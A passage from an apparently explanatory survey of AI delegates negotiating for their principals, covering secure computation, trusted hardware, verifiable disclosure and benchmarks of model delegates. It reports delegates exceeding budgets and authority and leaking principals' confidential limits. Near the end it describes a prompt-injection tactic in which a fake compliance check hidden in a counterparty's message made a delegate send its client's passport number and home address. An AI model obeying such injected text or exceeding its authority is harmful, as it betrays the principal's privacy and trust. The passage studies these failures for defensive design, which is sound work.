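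Rani's proof avoids the problem by assuming that the delegate caps offers at a public ceiling above the secret limit, and the paper recommends this for real use. But the experiments capped offers at the secret limit, so the proof doesn't cover them. With a public ceiling, in about half of all last rounds, a buyer's delegate would also offer more than its principal is willing to pay. It would be safer for the delegate to stop conceding at a random point below the secret limit, although this would lose some deals.

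The attackers in the main test had trained only on offers without noise and were poorly prepared for noisy ones, so Rani also tested a neural network that adapted to the noise. It guessed correctly 34.1% of the time, only slightly more than the ordinary network's 32.5%. But the random forest reached 40.2% without adapting, so the adapted network was not the strongest attack available. Retraining all three programs on noisy offers would be a better test, as would trying the simple attack on the last offer.

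All the negotiations were synthetic and followed the concession formula exactly. A language model's offers may be harder to read, or easier because of what it writes alongside them. The attackers also only watched the negotiations, whereas a real counterparty can choose its own offers to probe for the limit. If the limit stays the same over many negotiations, the counterparty can also average out the noise. Randomised offers may still help against a casual observer in a single negotiation. If the price is the main thing to protect, a fixed price gives stronger protection, because each delegate reveals only whether its principal accepts it.

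## Keeping reports secret and making them checkable

Random noise hides a principal's limit only partly, because the other side can still infer something about it from the delegate's offers. Cryptography and protected hardware can hide entire reports, even from the mediator that applies the rule. But a secret report can still be false, so a designer also has to give the other side a reason to believe it.

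### Computing on hidden reports

Secure multi-party computation, which calculates a result without revealing the inputs, can work by splitting each input into random-looking pieces. Suppose Ada's delegate reports 3 points for machine A, Ben's reports 1, and three servers have to add the two numbers. Each delegate picks three digits whose sum ends in the number it is reporting, and sends one digit to each server.

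| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Last digit of the row's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of Ada's 3 points | 7 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Pieces of Ben's 1 point | 4 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Last digit of each server's sum | 1 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

A single server sees two digits that could have come from any reports. The servers publish only their sums, which give the right answer, 4. Multiplying or comparing hidden numbers takes extra messages between the servers, but the servers can use these steps to calculate any formula.

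For the three machines, the computation takes two orderings and returns a split. It hides the orderings from the server operators and from outsiders, and it stops either delegate from reading the other's report before sending its own. But Ada's delegate can still infer Ben's ordering from the equal-points split, so hiding more from Ada requires a rule with a less informative result, such as turn-taking. A delegate can also still gain by reporting a false ordering, unless the rule is strategy-proof.

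Danish farmers used this technology in January 2008 to trade contracts for growing sugar beet, in an auction that Peter Bogetoft and colleagues described in 2009. About 1,200 farmers stated how much they would buy or sell at various prices. Their bids would have shown how profitable each farm was, and the country's only sugar processor, Danisco, could have used that information in later contract talks. Danisco, the growers' association and a research project therefore each ran one of three servers. Together the servers calculated the market price without anyone seeing the individual bids.

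Two delegates can also run such a computation without outside servers. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes agents that first check whether the buyer's limit is at least as high as the seller's. The check takes about 120 milliseconds and reveals only yes or no. But a seller that can repeat the check with different claimed limits can narrow down the buyer's limit. If that limit lies within a $1,000 range, ten checks can find it to within about a dollar. A protocol should therefore allow one check per deal and hold both sides to the limits they entered.

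Each later offer comes with a cryptographic proof that it falls within the sender's own range, but the sender chose that range and could have entered a false one. Roy and Singh report that their system leaks 14 bits of information, compared with 256 for a cloud service. Even 14 bits could be most of the secret, since a whole-dollar limit within the range of premiums in their insurance data contains only about 16 bits. They acknowledge that their measure leaves out what a counterparty can infer from quick replies and shrinking concessions.

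### Mediators who can cheat

Many protocols will still use an ordinary mediator because it is simpler, but that mediator may have reasons to break the rules. Suppose a seller runs a second-price auction in which the highest bid is $1,000 and the next is $700. The winner should pay $700, but the seller can claim that somebody else bid $990. The winner can't disprove this, because a rival could have bid that much.

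In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) call a protocol *credible* if the operator cannot gain by breaking the rules in a way that no single participant would detect. They study auctions that maximise the seller's revenue and in which only the winner pays. None of these has all three properties in the table.

| Auction | One round of sealed bids | Honest bids are best | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
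| The winner pays its own bid | Yes | No | Yes |
| The winner pays the second-highest bid | Yes | Yes | No |
| The price rises until one bidder is left | No | Yes | Yes |

*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) shows that even the auction in which winners pay their own bids stops being credible if bidders don't know the seller's cost. The seller can collect the other bids first and then quote the last bidder a different minimum price. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) predicts that cheating will be a bigger problem when bidders get little feedback, bid from a distance, or deal with a seller whose reputation matters little. All three conditions could easily hold with an automated mediator.

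A mediator between Ada and Ben could cheat in the same way. If it secretly favours Ada, it can give Ben the share he would have received if she had reported a different ordering. Ben's delegate will notice only if no report from Ada could have produced that share. The earlier list of Ada's possible lies therefore also shows what a dishonest mediator could do for her, though the mediator, unlike Ada's delegate, never has to guess Ben's ordering. If Ben's ordering is C, B, A, the mediator could gain her at most 0.2 points with the halving instruction, but a full point with the alphabetical one.

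### Proving that the operator followed a hidden rule

Publishing the rule and all the reports would expose this kind of cheating but also end the secrecy. A *zero-knowledge proof* avoids this conflict by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, use such proofs to let an operator keep even its rule secret. They motivate the idea with a story about Goethe, who wanted to find out how much a publisher would pay for a poem. He gave his lawyer a secret minimum price and invited the publisher to bid. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could bid exactly that much, and Goethe learned only that the publisher would pay at least the minimum.

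The cryptographic version needs no lawyer. In the case of a seller with a secret price, it takes three messages:

1. The seller sends a *commitment*, a string of numbers that works like a sealed envelope. The buyer can't read the price from it, and the seller can't change the price afterwards. A proof shows that the hidden rule gives the buyer no reason to lie.
2. The buyer states its value.
3. The seller announces the outcome and proves that it follows from the committed rule. If the price was too high, the buyer learns only that.

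Like the security of web pages, these guarantees assume that nobody has enough computing power to break standard encryption. The method protects the operator's secrets, such as its costs, but the buyer still reports its value to the seller. To protect Ben from a dishonest mediator, each delegate would also have to publish a commitment to its ordering, and the mediator would have to prove that the split follows from both orderings. That still wouldn't prevent a leak like the lawyer's, because the mediator can't prove that it didn't tell Ada's delegate what Ben reported.

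### Delegates that can forget

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a computer chip. It runs a program in memory that even the computer's owner can't read, and it can produce an *attestation*, a signed statement of which program is running. Two delegates can negotiate inside it under a program that deletes everything if they don't reach a deal.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies this to an inventor who needs an investor. The investor won't pay before seeing the invention but could use it without paying after seeing it, so the inventor shows nothing. Suppose the invention would be worth $1 million with the investor's help and $400,000 without it. Inside the protected hardware, the inventor's delegate can safely reveal everything, and the two delegates split the extra $600,000 equally. The investor pays the inventor $700,000, which is the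 original $400,000 plus half of the extra, and keeps the remaining $300,000.

The hardware can be broken, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several hardware providers, so that at least k of them would have to collude to steal it. If each provider's breach has a probability p of detection and detection leads to a penalty C, the most valuable secret the arrangement can protect is

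k × C × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k

With a penalty of $1 million and a 50% chance of detection, one provider can protect a secret worth $1 million, and three can protect one worth $21 million. One line of the paper's derivation uses a different detection probability, which doesn't lead to this formula. The $21 million figure depends on each breach having its own chance of detection, so it would be too high if a single flaw let an attacker into all three providers' chips unnoticed.

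A spending cap limits the damage from mistakes by the investor's delegate. In one of the paper's examples, random payment errors eliminate the investor's expected gain once they reach 0.4, on a scale where the best invention is worth 1. With a cap, the investor can tolerate errors of up to 0.6.

In repeated negotiations, the hardware makes a promise to delete the conversation easier to believe, because the attestation shows that the program will do so. This helps mainly when talks fail, because an agreement still reveals something about both sides.

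Delegates also have to recognise when they are protected. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models answer an investor's question about an invention, and a judge model scored how much they disclosed. The hardware and attestations in the experiment were imaginary.

| What the inventor's delegate was told | Average disclosure (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| It is not in protected hardware | 0.30 |
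| It is in protected hardware, with no evidence | 0.45 |
| It is in protected hardware, and the attestation passed | 0.47 |
| It is in protected hardware, but the attestation failed | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed attestation. But on average an unsupported claim of safety raised disclosure almost as much as a claim with proof, so a counterparty could get secrets from these models by lying about the hardware. A passing attestation raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure score from 0.24 to 0.64 but made GPT-4o disclose much less. It would be safer to have ordinary software verify the attestation and give the delegate the secret only if the check passes.

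### What a delegate can prove

A delegate can back up some claims with documents signed by a third party, and it doesn't always have to show the whole document. Suppose a buyer has $1,000 in the bank and wants to prove it has at least $700. The bank takes a random number and scrambles it ten times, once for each $100, using a *hash function*. This function is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The bank signs the result and gives the buyer the starting number.

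The buyer scrambles the starting number three times and shows the seller the result. The seller scrambles that seven more times and gets the number the bank signed. A buyer with only $600 could not do this, because the bank would have scrambled that buyer's starting number six times. The buyer would have to run the function backwards to find a number seven steps before the signed one. The seller can't tell how many times the buyer scrambled the starting number, so it doesn't learn the full balance.

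This proves that the buyer could pay $700, but not that it would. A buyer that wants a lower price would like to prove that it has no more than $700, but it can't do so this way because it might have another account.

| Claim | Possible evidence | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| "We can pay $700" | A signed bank balance | Whether the buyer would pay that much |
| "Tuesday is taken" | A signed calendar entry | Whether the appointment could move |
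| "Another supplier offered us $650" | The signed offer | Whether the goods are as good |
| "Machine A matters most to Ada" | Usage logs or a customer's deadline | How much she cares about A compared with B |

Preference orderings are among the hardest claims to prove, because no bank record or calendar shows how much somebody cares about something. Logs and deadlines provide only indirect evidence, and a principal can choose which of them to show.

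A proof also establishes only the properties that somebody asked about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who receives proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, and who expects a forklift but gets an elephant. A player can even manipulate another with a true statement. In an example from *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), a cautious player chooses the branch of a game with the better guaranteed payoff. The other player truthfully reveals what it would do on one branch, which raises the cautious player's guaranteed payoff there. The cautious player switches to that branch, and the other player's payoff rises from 2 to 3.

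### When silence counts as bad news

If a delegate can prove something but stays silent, the other side can learn something from that silence. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed this in 1981. Suppose sellers are offering used machines worth $100, $200, $300, $400 or $500, with equal numbers at each value. Each seller can prove its machine's value or say nothing. For a machine whose seller says nothing, buyers pay the average value of all such machines.

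| Value of the machines whose sellers are silent | Price without proof | Sellers who now gain by showing proof |
|---|---|---|
| $100 to $500 | $300 | $400 and $500 |
| $100 to $300 | $200 | $300 |
| $100 and $200 | $150 | $200 |
| $100 | $100 | None |

Economists call this process *unravelling*. It can make optional proof effectively compulsory, because a delegate that withholds it will be treated as having the worst possible news. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang note in *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) that the US Congress had this concern in mind in 2008, when it barred health insurers from basing contracts on genetic tests. A protocol can likewise forbid delegates from attaching certain kinds of proof.

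Unravelling stops early if some honest sellers have no proof. Suppose half of the sellers in the example lack documents. Buyers then can't tell a seller who is hiding a bad machine from one who has no documents. A machine without proof sells for about $257, so sellers who could prove a value of $100 or $200 stay silent. Unravelling can also stop if proof costs money or buyers are naive.

Disclosure may never start if the other side can use the proof to take the whole gain. A buyer that proves it would pay $1,000 will be charged $1,000. Ali and colleagues show that vaguer proofs can still help in such cases. Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000 and the seller has no costs. The seller's most profitable single price is $500. If buyers who value the product at less than $500 prove that they do, the seller does best to charge them $250, so those who value it at more than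 $250 now buy. The other buyers still pay $500. But in some other equilibria, the possibility of disclosure leaves buyers worse off.

Finally, the other side may have too few options to react to small differences. In an example from *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026), product quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a buyer takes the product with a profitable add-on only if it expects a quality of at least 0.75. Suppose the seller makes no profit on the product alone. It then only needs to prove that the quality is above 0.5, because the buyer will expect an average of 0.75. A seller with a quality of 0.9 has no reason to prove more, since the buyer is already taking both.

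### Revealing only to a delegate that will reciprocate

A party may also withhold proof because it would reveal other information that could be used against it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the example of two countries that may go to war over territory. One country could avoid war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point, which the other country could then attack. So it refuses the inspection, and the two may fight a war that both would rather avoid.

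Their solution is a program that discloses its side's information only if the other side's program will also disclose and then carry out an agreed plan. In the war example, the second country would admit inspectors only if the first country's program had ruled out attacking the weak point. If one side's program would break the plan, the other side's program discloses nothing and punishes that side.

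DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such programs can support any feasible outcome in equilibrium, including any efficient one, as long as each side gets at least what it could secure while being punished. Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility theorem doesn't apply because it concerns traders who can lie about their values, whereas these disclosures are verified.

Each program has to predict what the other will do, which depends on what the first will do, and so on without end. DiGiovanni and Clifton's version ends this chain of predictions by making each program disclose and cooperate unconditionally with a small probability ε, using a shared random signal so that both do this at the same step. A cheater can exploit this unconditional behavior, but its gain is at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game. If ε is 1%, the gain is at most about 2% of that payoff.

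The transparency requirements are severe because each side has to read the other's program, be sure it is the one running, and show its own without exposing the private information inside. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that current AI systems lack these abilities. They suggest letting copies of the agents inspect each other in a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything it shouldn't, much like the protected hardware for inventors. A designer would also need some way to verify orderings, because even a complete reading of Ada's delegate would show only the ordering she gave it, which could be false.

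Transparent programs can still fail to agree on which efficient outcome to choose. In an example from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025), two assistants have to agree on a meeting time. Each insists on its principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way, so the meeting never happens. The paper's remedy is for both programs to agree in advance to renegotiate if their demands conflict, for example by taking a third slot that both prefer to no meeting.

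### Committing to silence

Sometimes a principal does better with a delegate that can't disclose anything. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a principal is equally likely to be strong or weak and an opponent decides how to attack. The principal's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Major attack | Minor attack | No attack |
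|---|---|---|---|
| Strong principal | 0, −2 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Weak principal | −10, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |

If the opponent learns nothing, its expected payoff is 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from none. It therefore chooses the minor attack, and the principal gets 2 whether strong or weak.

Now suppose the principal has an AI that knows the principal's strength, can prove it, and always acts in the principal's interest. If the principal is strong, the AI proves it, so the opponent doesn't attack and the principal gets 3. The opponent therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, which gives a weak principal −10. On average, the principal gets −3.5 instead of 2.

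The principal has to commit to silence before it knows whether it is strong, because a strong principal would rather show its proof. The commitment means giving up 1 point when strong to avoid losing 12 when weak. The opponent also has to know about the commitment, or it will still treat silence as a sign of weakness. A principal could keep the documents from its delegate, but the opponent can't easily check that. A protocol that blocks all attachments from both sides is easier to verify.

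Even private advice can leave a principal worse off. In another example by Mattsson and colleagues, an AI tells only its principal which of two situations is real. The principal then does best to act on this knowledge. The opponent anticipates this and changes its own move, which lowers the principal's payoff from 3 to 2.

### Testing a claim with a reverse offer

A delegate can test a claimed ordering without documents. Gratch and colleagues suggest making a counteroffer that would be worth as much to the other side as its own offer if its claim were true. If Ada's delegate copies Ben's ordering and offers to keep A and B, Ben's delegate can propose the reverse.

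| | Ada's points on her claimed ordering | Ada's true points | Ben's true points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's offer: she gets A and B | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| The reverse: she gets C | 3 | 1 | 3 |

If Ada is honest, she would be equally happy with either deal, but if she is lying, she has to accept 4 points less than her own offer would give her or explain why she refuses. Ben loses nothing from the test, because he gets 3 points either way.

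A protocol could make the test automatic by tossing a coin to decide who gets which bundle whenever two reported orderings match. Ada would then get either 5 points or 1 if she told the fixed-pie lie, an average of 3, compared with 4 if she reported honestly.

When the test isn't automatic, a capable liar can respond in several ways. The liar's delegate could claim that A and B are useful only together, so C is no substitute. Ben's delegate can't easily check this, but the protocol could require both sides to declare such connections before any offers. The liar could also tell a smaller lie. If Ada's delegate overstates machine B by reporting B, A, C, the equal-points rule gives her A and 0.6 of B. Ben could test this report by offering her all of B and 0.4 of A, which would be worth the same to her if the report were true. That offer would actually give her only 3.2 points instead of 4.2,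 but it would also leave Ben with 3.6 instead of 3.8. He would therefore risk losing 0.2 points to catch a lie that had reduced his share by only 0.2.

A delegate that refuses a reverse offer may still be honest. Rank points measure value only roughly, so its principal may really prefer one of two deals that look equal. Several refusals would be stronger evidence of lying. Gratch and colleagues also point out that customers could catch a company that tells each of them a different lie by comparing what they were told, but confidential negotiations would prevent this.

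### Looking for signs of lying

In *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations*, Nazari and Gratch (2016) analysed a large collection of face-to-face negotiations. They found that dishonest negotiators won while seeming fair, as the theory of the fixed-pie lie predicts, but also gave off signals that an algorithm could use to detect them. Gratch and colleagues mention one such signal, a mismatch between what negotiators say they want and what they offer.

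This evidence may not carry over to AI delegates. A delegate that negotiates in text has no face or voice that could reveal a lie. It can also calculate which offers fit its false ordering and make only those, which removes the mismatch. If it has access to the detector, it can test each message and rewrite any that the detector flags. Honest delegates may trigger false alarms because they express themselves clumsily or their principals change their minds. A reverse offer would therefore be a safer response to an alarm than a penalty.

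## Testing whether the delegates serve their principals

A strategy-proof rule or a reverse offer acts on the report a delegate submits, which also depends on what the principal told the delegate and what the delegate did with that information. If principals gain by misleading their own delegates, false preference orderings will reach the protocol even when every delegate is honest. An honest, loyal delegate can also bargain so badly that its principal gets almost nothing.

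### Within-range regret

Dube measures how much a principal can gain by lying to its own delegate. Suppose a bidder values an item at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its only rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale. The winner pays its own bid. The bidder's delegate bids whatever value its principal reports.

If the principal reports the item's true value of 0.8, the delegate wins 80% of the time but pays 0.8 for each win, so the principal earns nothing. If the principal reports 0.4, the delegate wins 40% of the time at a profit of 0.4, for an average of 0.16. No other report does better, because a report of b earns b × (0.8 − b) on average, which is highest at b = 0.4.

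A delegate's *range* is the set of actions that its principal can get it to take by reporting one thing or another. Its *within-range regret* is

(payoff from the best action in the range) − (payoff from the action that an honest report produces)

Both payoffs use the principal's true preferences and assume that everyone else is honest. Here the within-range regret is 0.16 − 0 = 0.16, which is also what the principal gains by lying. Dube proves that the two amounts are always equal. The principal can influence the delegate only through its report, and the range is exactly the set of actions that its possible reports can produce. The best report therefore gives the same payoff as the best action in the range, and subtracting the honest payoff gives both the gain from lying and the regret.

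Whether a principal gains by lying to its delegate depends on the delegate as well as the auction rule. If the winner pays the rival's bid instead of its own, a principal with the simple delegate has no reason to lie. An honest report earns 0.32 on average, while a report of 0.4 earns 0.24. But a delegate that always bids half the reported value would bid too low in that auction, so its principal would gain by exaggerating. A strategy-proof rule therefore doesn't guarantee that principals will be honest with their delegates.

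A delegate with no within-range regret can still serve its principal poorly. If it bids 0.1 whatever its principal reports, the principal can't gain by lying, but the delegate earns only 0.07. A tester should therefore also measure ordinary regret, which compares the result of honest reporting with the result of the best possible action. Dube generated 60,000 random games and found that within-range regret was smaller than ordinary regret in 58% of them and zero in 20%.

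### Safety rules that reward exaggeration

A better delegate bids half the reported value in the auction where the winner pays its own bid. An honest report of 0.8 then leads to the best bid, 0.4. If the developer adds the safety rule described earlier, which caps bids at 40% of the reported value, an honest report leads to a bid of 0.32, which earns 0.1536. By reporting 1.0, or 1.25 times the true value, the principal gets the bid back to 0.4 and earns 0.16. The principal can therefore still get the best bid under the cap, but only by overstating its value.

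Dube proves that if there is a single best action, no constraint on a delegate can have all three of these properties:

- It is *binding*, meaning that an honest report doesn't lead to the best action.
- It is *truthful*, meaning that no false report does better than an honest one.
- It is *capability-preserving*, meaning that some report still leads to the best action.

If some report still leads to the best action and no report does better than honesty, then an honest report must also lead to the best action, so the constraint isn't binding.

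The table applies three different caps to the delegate that bids half the reported value. The true value is 0.8.

| Cap on the bid | Bid after an honest report | Profit from honesty | Best profit from any report | Missing property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.16 | Binding |
| 40% of the reported value | 0.32 | 0.1536 | 0.16 | Truthful |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Capability-preserving |

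A developer who wants to stop high bids should use a cap that doesn't depend on the report, like the last one. The principal loses 0.01, but a false report can't raise the cap.

A constraint can also seem harmless when each delegate is considered separately but leave a pair of them worse off. In one of Dube's examples, two delegates each choose between a joint project and a safe option. If both choose the project, each gets 4, but a delegate that chooses it alone gets nothing. The safe option always gives 3. A delegate that expects the other to choose the project half the time does better with the safe option, so forbidding the project seems harmless. But the ban prevents both delegates from choosing it together, which lowers the highest possible total from 8 to 6. Developers should therefore test constrained delegates against each other.

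### Measuring the incentive on real models

In July 2026, Dube tested 25 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI as bidding delegates. Each model bid for a client against a rival whose bid was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 300, and the winner paid its own bid. A program lowered bids above 40 by keeping the first 40 units and only 40% of the rest. Dube instructed the models to maximise the client's expected profit and didn't tell them about the program.

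For a client with a true value of 200, most models bid 100. The program cut this to 64, which gave the client an expected profit of 29.0. If the client instead reported a value of 375, the final bid rose to about 99 and the expected profit rose 15%, to 33.3.

With each of the 25 models, clients could gain by exaggerating their values. Seventeen models bid exactly half of every reported value, up to the maximum bid of 300. Clients of these models did best by reporting, on average, 1.76 times their true value. Some smaller models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, had less within-range regret, but only because they bid less precisely.

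Once a model bids sensibly, the gain from exaggerating follows from the arithmetic of the cap. Dube chose that cap, so the experiment doesn't show that the safety training of real models has the same effect. Measuring the incentive from models' own refusals is still an open problem. Dube's measurement took only 25 queries per model.

Dube also recalculated the results with a fixed cap of 40. Clients then had no reason to lie to any model, but they lost 16.2 units on average, about 43% of what the best bids would have earned.

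In another test, five models chose from a list of allowed bids, so no program had to change the bids afterwards. Four chose the best bid, so their clients had no reason to lie. The fifth, GPT-4o, bid three-quarters of the value when half was best. Dube's list always included the best bid, so the constraint did not make the client worse off. The test mainly shows that most of these models can pick the best option from a short list.

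Telling the models about the cap worked less well. When Dube gave the same five models the formula and asked them to correct for it, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 did so almost perfectly. GPT-4o, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash overcorrected, and their clients could then gain more from a false report than before. A developer who has to limit a delegate should probably have it choose among permitted actions rather than rely on it to work backwards from a formula.

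### Delegates that refuse to lie

Suppose a developer trains Ada's delegate never to misreport her ordering. A program applies the equal-points rule and halves every machine if the reports match. Ada knows that Ben's ordering is C, B, A. If she tells her delegate that hers is B, A, C, the delegate passes this on in good faith, and she gets 4.2 points instead of 4. Ben is no better off than if the delegate had lied. The refusal to lie is binding and capability-preserving, so by Dube's theorem it can't also be truthful.

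The refusal still helps in two ways. Ada now has to find the lie herself, whereas a delegate willing to lie could search for one in every negotiation. Misleading her own delegate is also risky for her. Suppose the two delegates negotiate over the split, and Ben's delegate makes the reverse offer described earlier, with all of B and 0.4 of A for Ada. Her delegate believes that this is worth the same to her as A and 0.6 of B, so it may accept. She would then get 3.2 points from an offer that her delegate would have refused if it knew her true ordering.

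Changing the rule is a better solution. Under turn-taking, Ada's best report is an honest one, so she loses nothing by having an honest delegate and has no reason to mislead it. Alternatively, the delegate could infer her ordering from records of which machines she uses. That would prevent her from giving a false report, but she might then switch to a delegate that accepts whatever she tells it.

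A tester has to measure loyalty and honesty separately, because a delegate can have either without the other. If Ada's delegate will tell any lie that helps her, she can safely be honest with it, but it will lie to Ben when that helps her. A delegate provided by a platform may serve the platform instead of its principal. Dube points out that nobody yet certifies whose interests a delegate serves, and suggests telling an uncertified delegate only as much as it needs to reach the best outcome.

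### Whether principals notice a weak delegate

The evidence suggests that principals often can't judge their own delegates. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the market mentioned at the start, Claude agents traded real goods. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then had $100 each to spend and bargained without consulting them.

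Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The employees exchanged their goods according to one of the all-Opus markets, where the 186 deals were worth just over $4,000 in total.

| | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
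|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance of selling an item | 7 percentage points higher (not statistically significant) |

These differences matter because the median price was only $12. In one case, a seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did.

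People rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 Haiku's. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. But 28 people are too few to rule out that many could tell the difference, and a deal can seem fair even if a better agent would have saved a few dollars. Still, a designer can't rely on users' complaints to reveal that a delegate is weak.

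Instructions mattered less than the choice of model. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices. Buyers who told their agents to bargain aggressively didn't pay less.

A delegate can also submit a false ordering because it has misunderstood its principal. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to trade and talked to Claude for five minutes about their tastes. They also ranked ten books. The agents' rankings agreed with the employees' on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this good for such a short conversation, but the agents still got about 18 of the 45 pairs wrong. Missing information of this kind hurt the market more than poor trading did. In a protocol that exchanges orderings, the other side couldn't distinguish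 such mistakes from lies.

### Strong delegates against weak ones

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, measured how much an unequal match between AI negotiators can cost. Nine models bargained over 50 products drawn from a set of electronic devices, vehicles and properties. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 80% of the wholesale cost to 120% of the retail price. Each negotiation could last up to 30 rounds.

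The researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal in every pairing. When DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1%.

| Weak model | Weak buyer, strong seller: change in price | Strong buyer, weak seller: change in price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about +2% | −14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about +2% | −7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +1.1% | −6.9% |

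Weak sellers lost much more than weak buyers. The percentages compare sale prices, so a seller's percentage loss in profit, after paying the wholesale cost, would be larger. They are also based on average dollar amounts, so expensive items such as houses affect them much more than phones do. All these models are old, so we can infer little about current delegates from the exact figures.

Some delegates also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Ordinary software can prevent this by blocking any payment above the budget.

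Buyers also bargained less hard when they had more money. The average discount varied by almost 9 percentage points across budgets. Part of this gap is automatic, because a buyer with a small budget can only close deals at low prices. But some buyers with budgets above the retail price told the seller their budget and then paid more than the retail price. The principal of such a delegate would do better to claim a budget equal to the retail price. This is another case of within-range regret, caused here by poor bargaining rather than a safety rule.

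### Closing a deal without serving the principal

A delegate can complete its task and still get a bad result for its principal. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, released in May 2026, therefore scores the share of the available value that a delegate wins, from 0 if the other side gets everything to 1 if the principal does. A second score compares each of the delegate's steps with what a simple, careful program would have done. This distinguishes skill from luck, since a delegate that accepts the first offer may happen to receive a good one.

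Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in two settings. In one, the delegate scheduled a meeting with someone whose preferences for time slots were the reverse of its user's. In the other, it bought a product from a seller whose first price was above the buyer's limit. Gemini 3 Flash always played the other side, and each negotiation had at most ten rounds.

The delegates scheduled almost every meeting and closed almost every sale. In scheduling, GPT-4.1 worked carefully and got a good outcome in 63% of tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 90%. But as buyers, all four models won almost none of the available value. GPT-4.1 was careless and got a poor price in 95% of purchases. The other three bargained carefully but got a poor price in about 90%. Telling the delegates to consult every source and push for the best outcome raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.21 in scheduling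 and 0.12 in purchases, but barely changed GPT-4.1's.

These buyers did far worse than the uninformed traders in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' study, who took more than half of the gain. This may have been partly because Microsoft's seller always named the first price. Cosentino and colleagues found that the first price strongly influences the final one, so the low scores may reflect the bargaining order as well as the buyers' skill. A fair test should let each side open half of the negotiations.

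Developers can also train a delegate on a public test. Hua and colleagues, for example, trained their small model partly on both of Microsoft's settings. A designer should therefore keep some test cases private.

Liu checks for specific breaches of duty with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a benchmark of 252 consumer situations, such as a refund dispute or the sale of a bicycle. The other side uses seven different tactics in each. The delegate's instructions give the terms it may accept alone, the terms that need its principal's approval, and the principal's limit. The principal tightens that limit partway through in 30% of situations, and the right outcome is to walk away in 10%. Liu counts a result as a *faithful success* if the delegate reaches the right outcome without going beyond the limit, exceeding its authority or revealing confidential facts.

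Liu tested 17 models whose weights are public. The table shows five of them and a simple rule-based program.

| | Deals closed | Faithful successes | Revealed the limit | Accepted terms beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 82% | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 82% | 75% | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74% | 50% | 33% | 5% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 70% | 40% | 48% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 53% | 38% | 18% | 3% |
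| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 44% | 6% | 80% | 3% |

Granite-4.2-30B almost never accepted terms beyond its principal's limit, but it revealed that limit to the other side in nearly half of the negotiations. Across all 17 models, 48% of agreements involved at least one breach. After principals tightened their limits, 13% of the agreements their delegates reached met only the old limit.

The most damaging tactic was hiding an instruction in the other side's message. For example, a fake compliance check led one delegate to send its client's passport number and home address. Delegates followed such instructions in 5% to 57% of cases, depending on the model.

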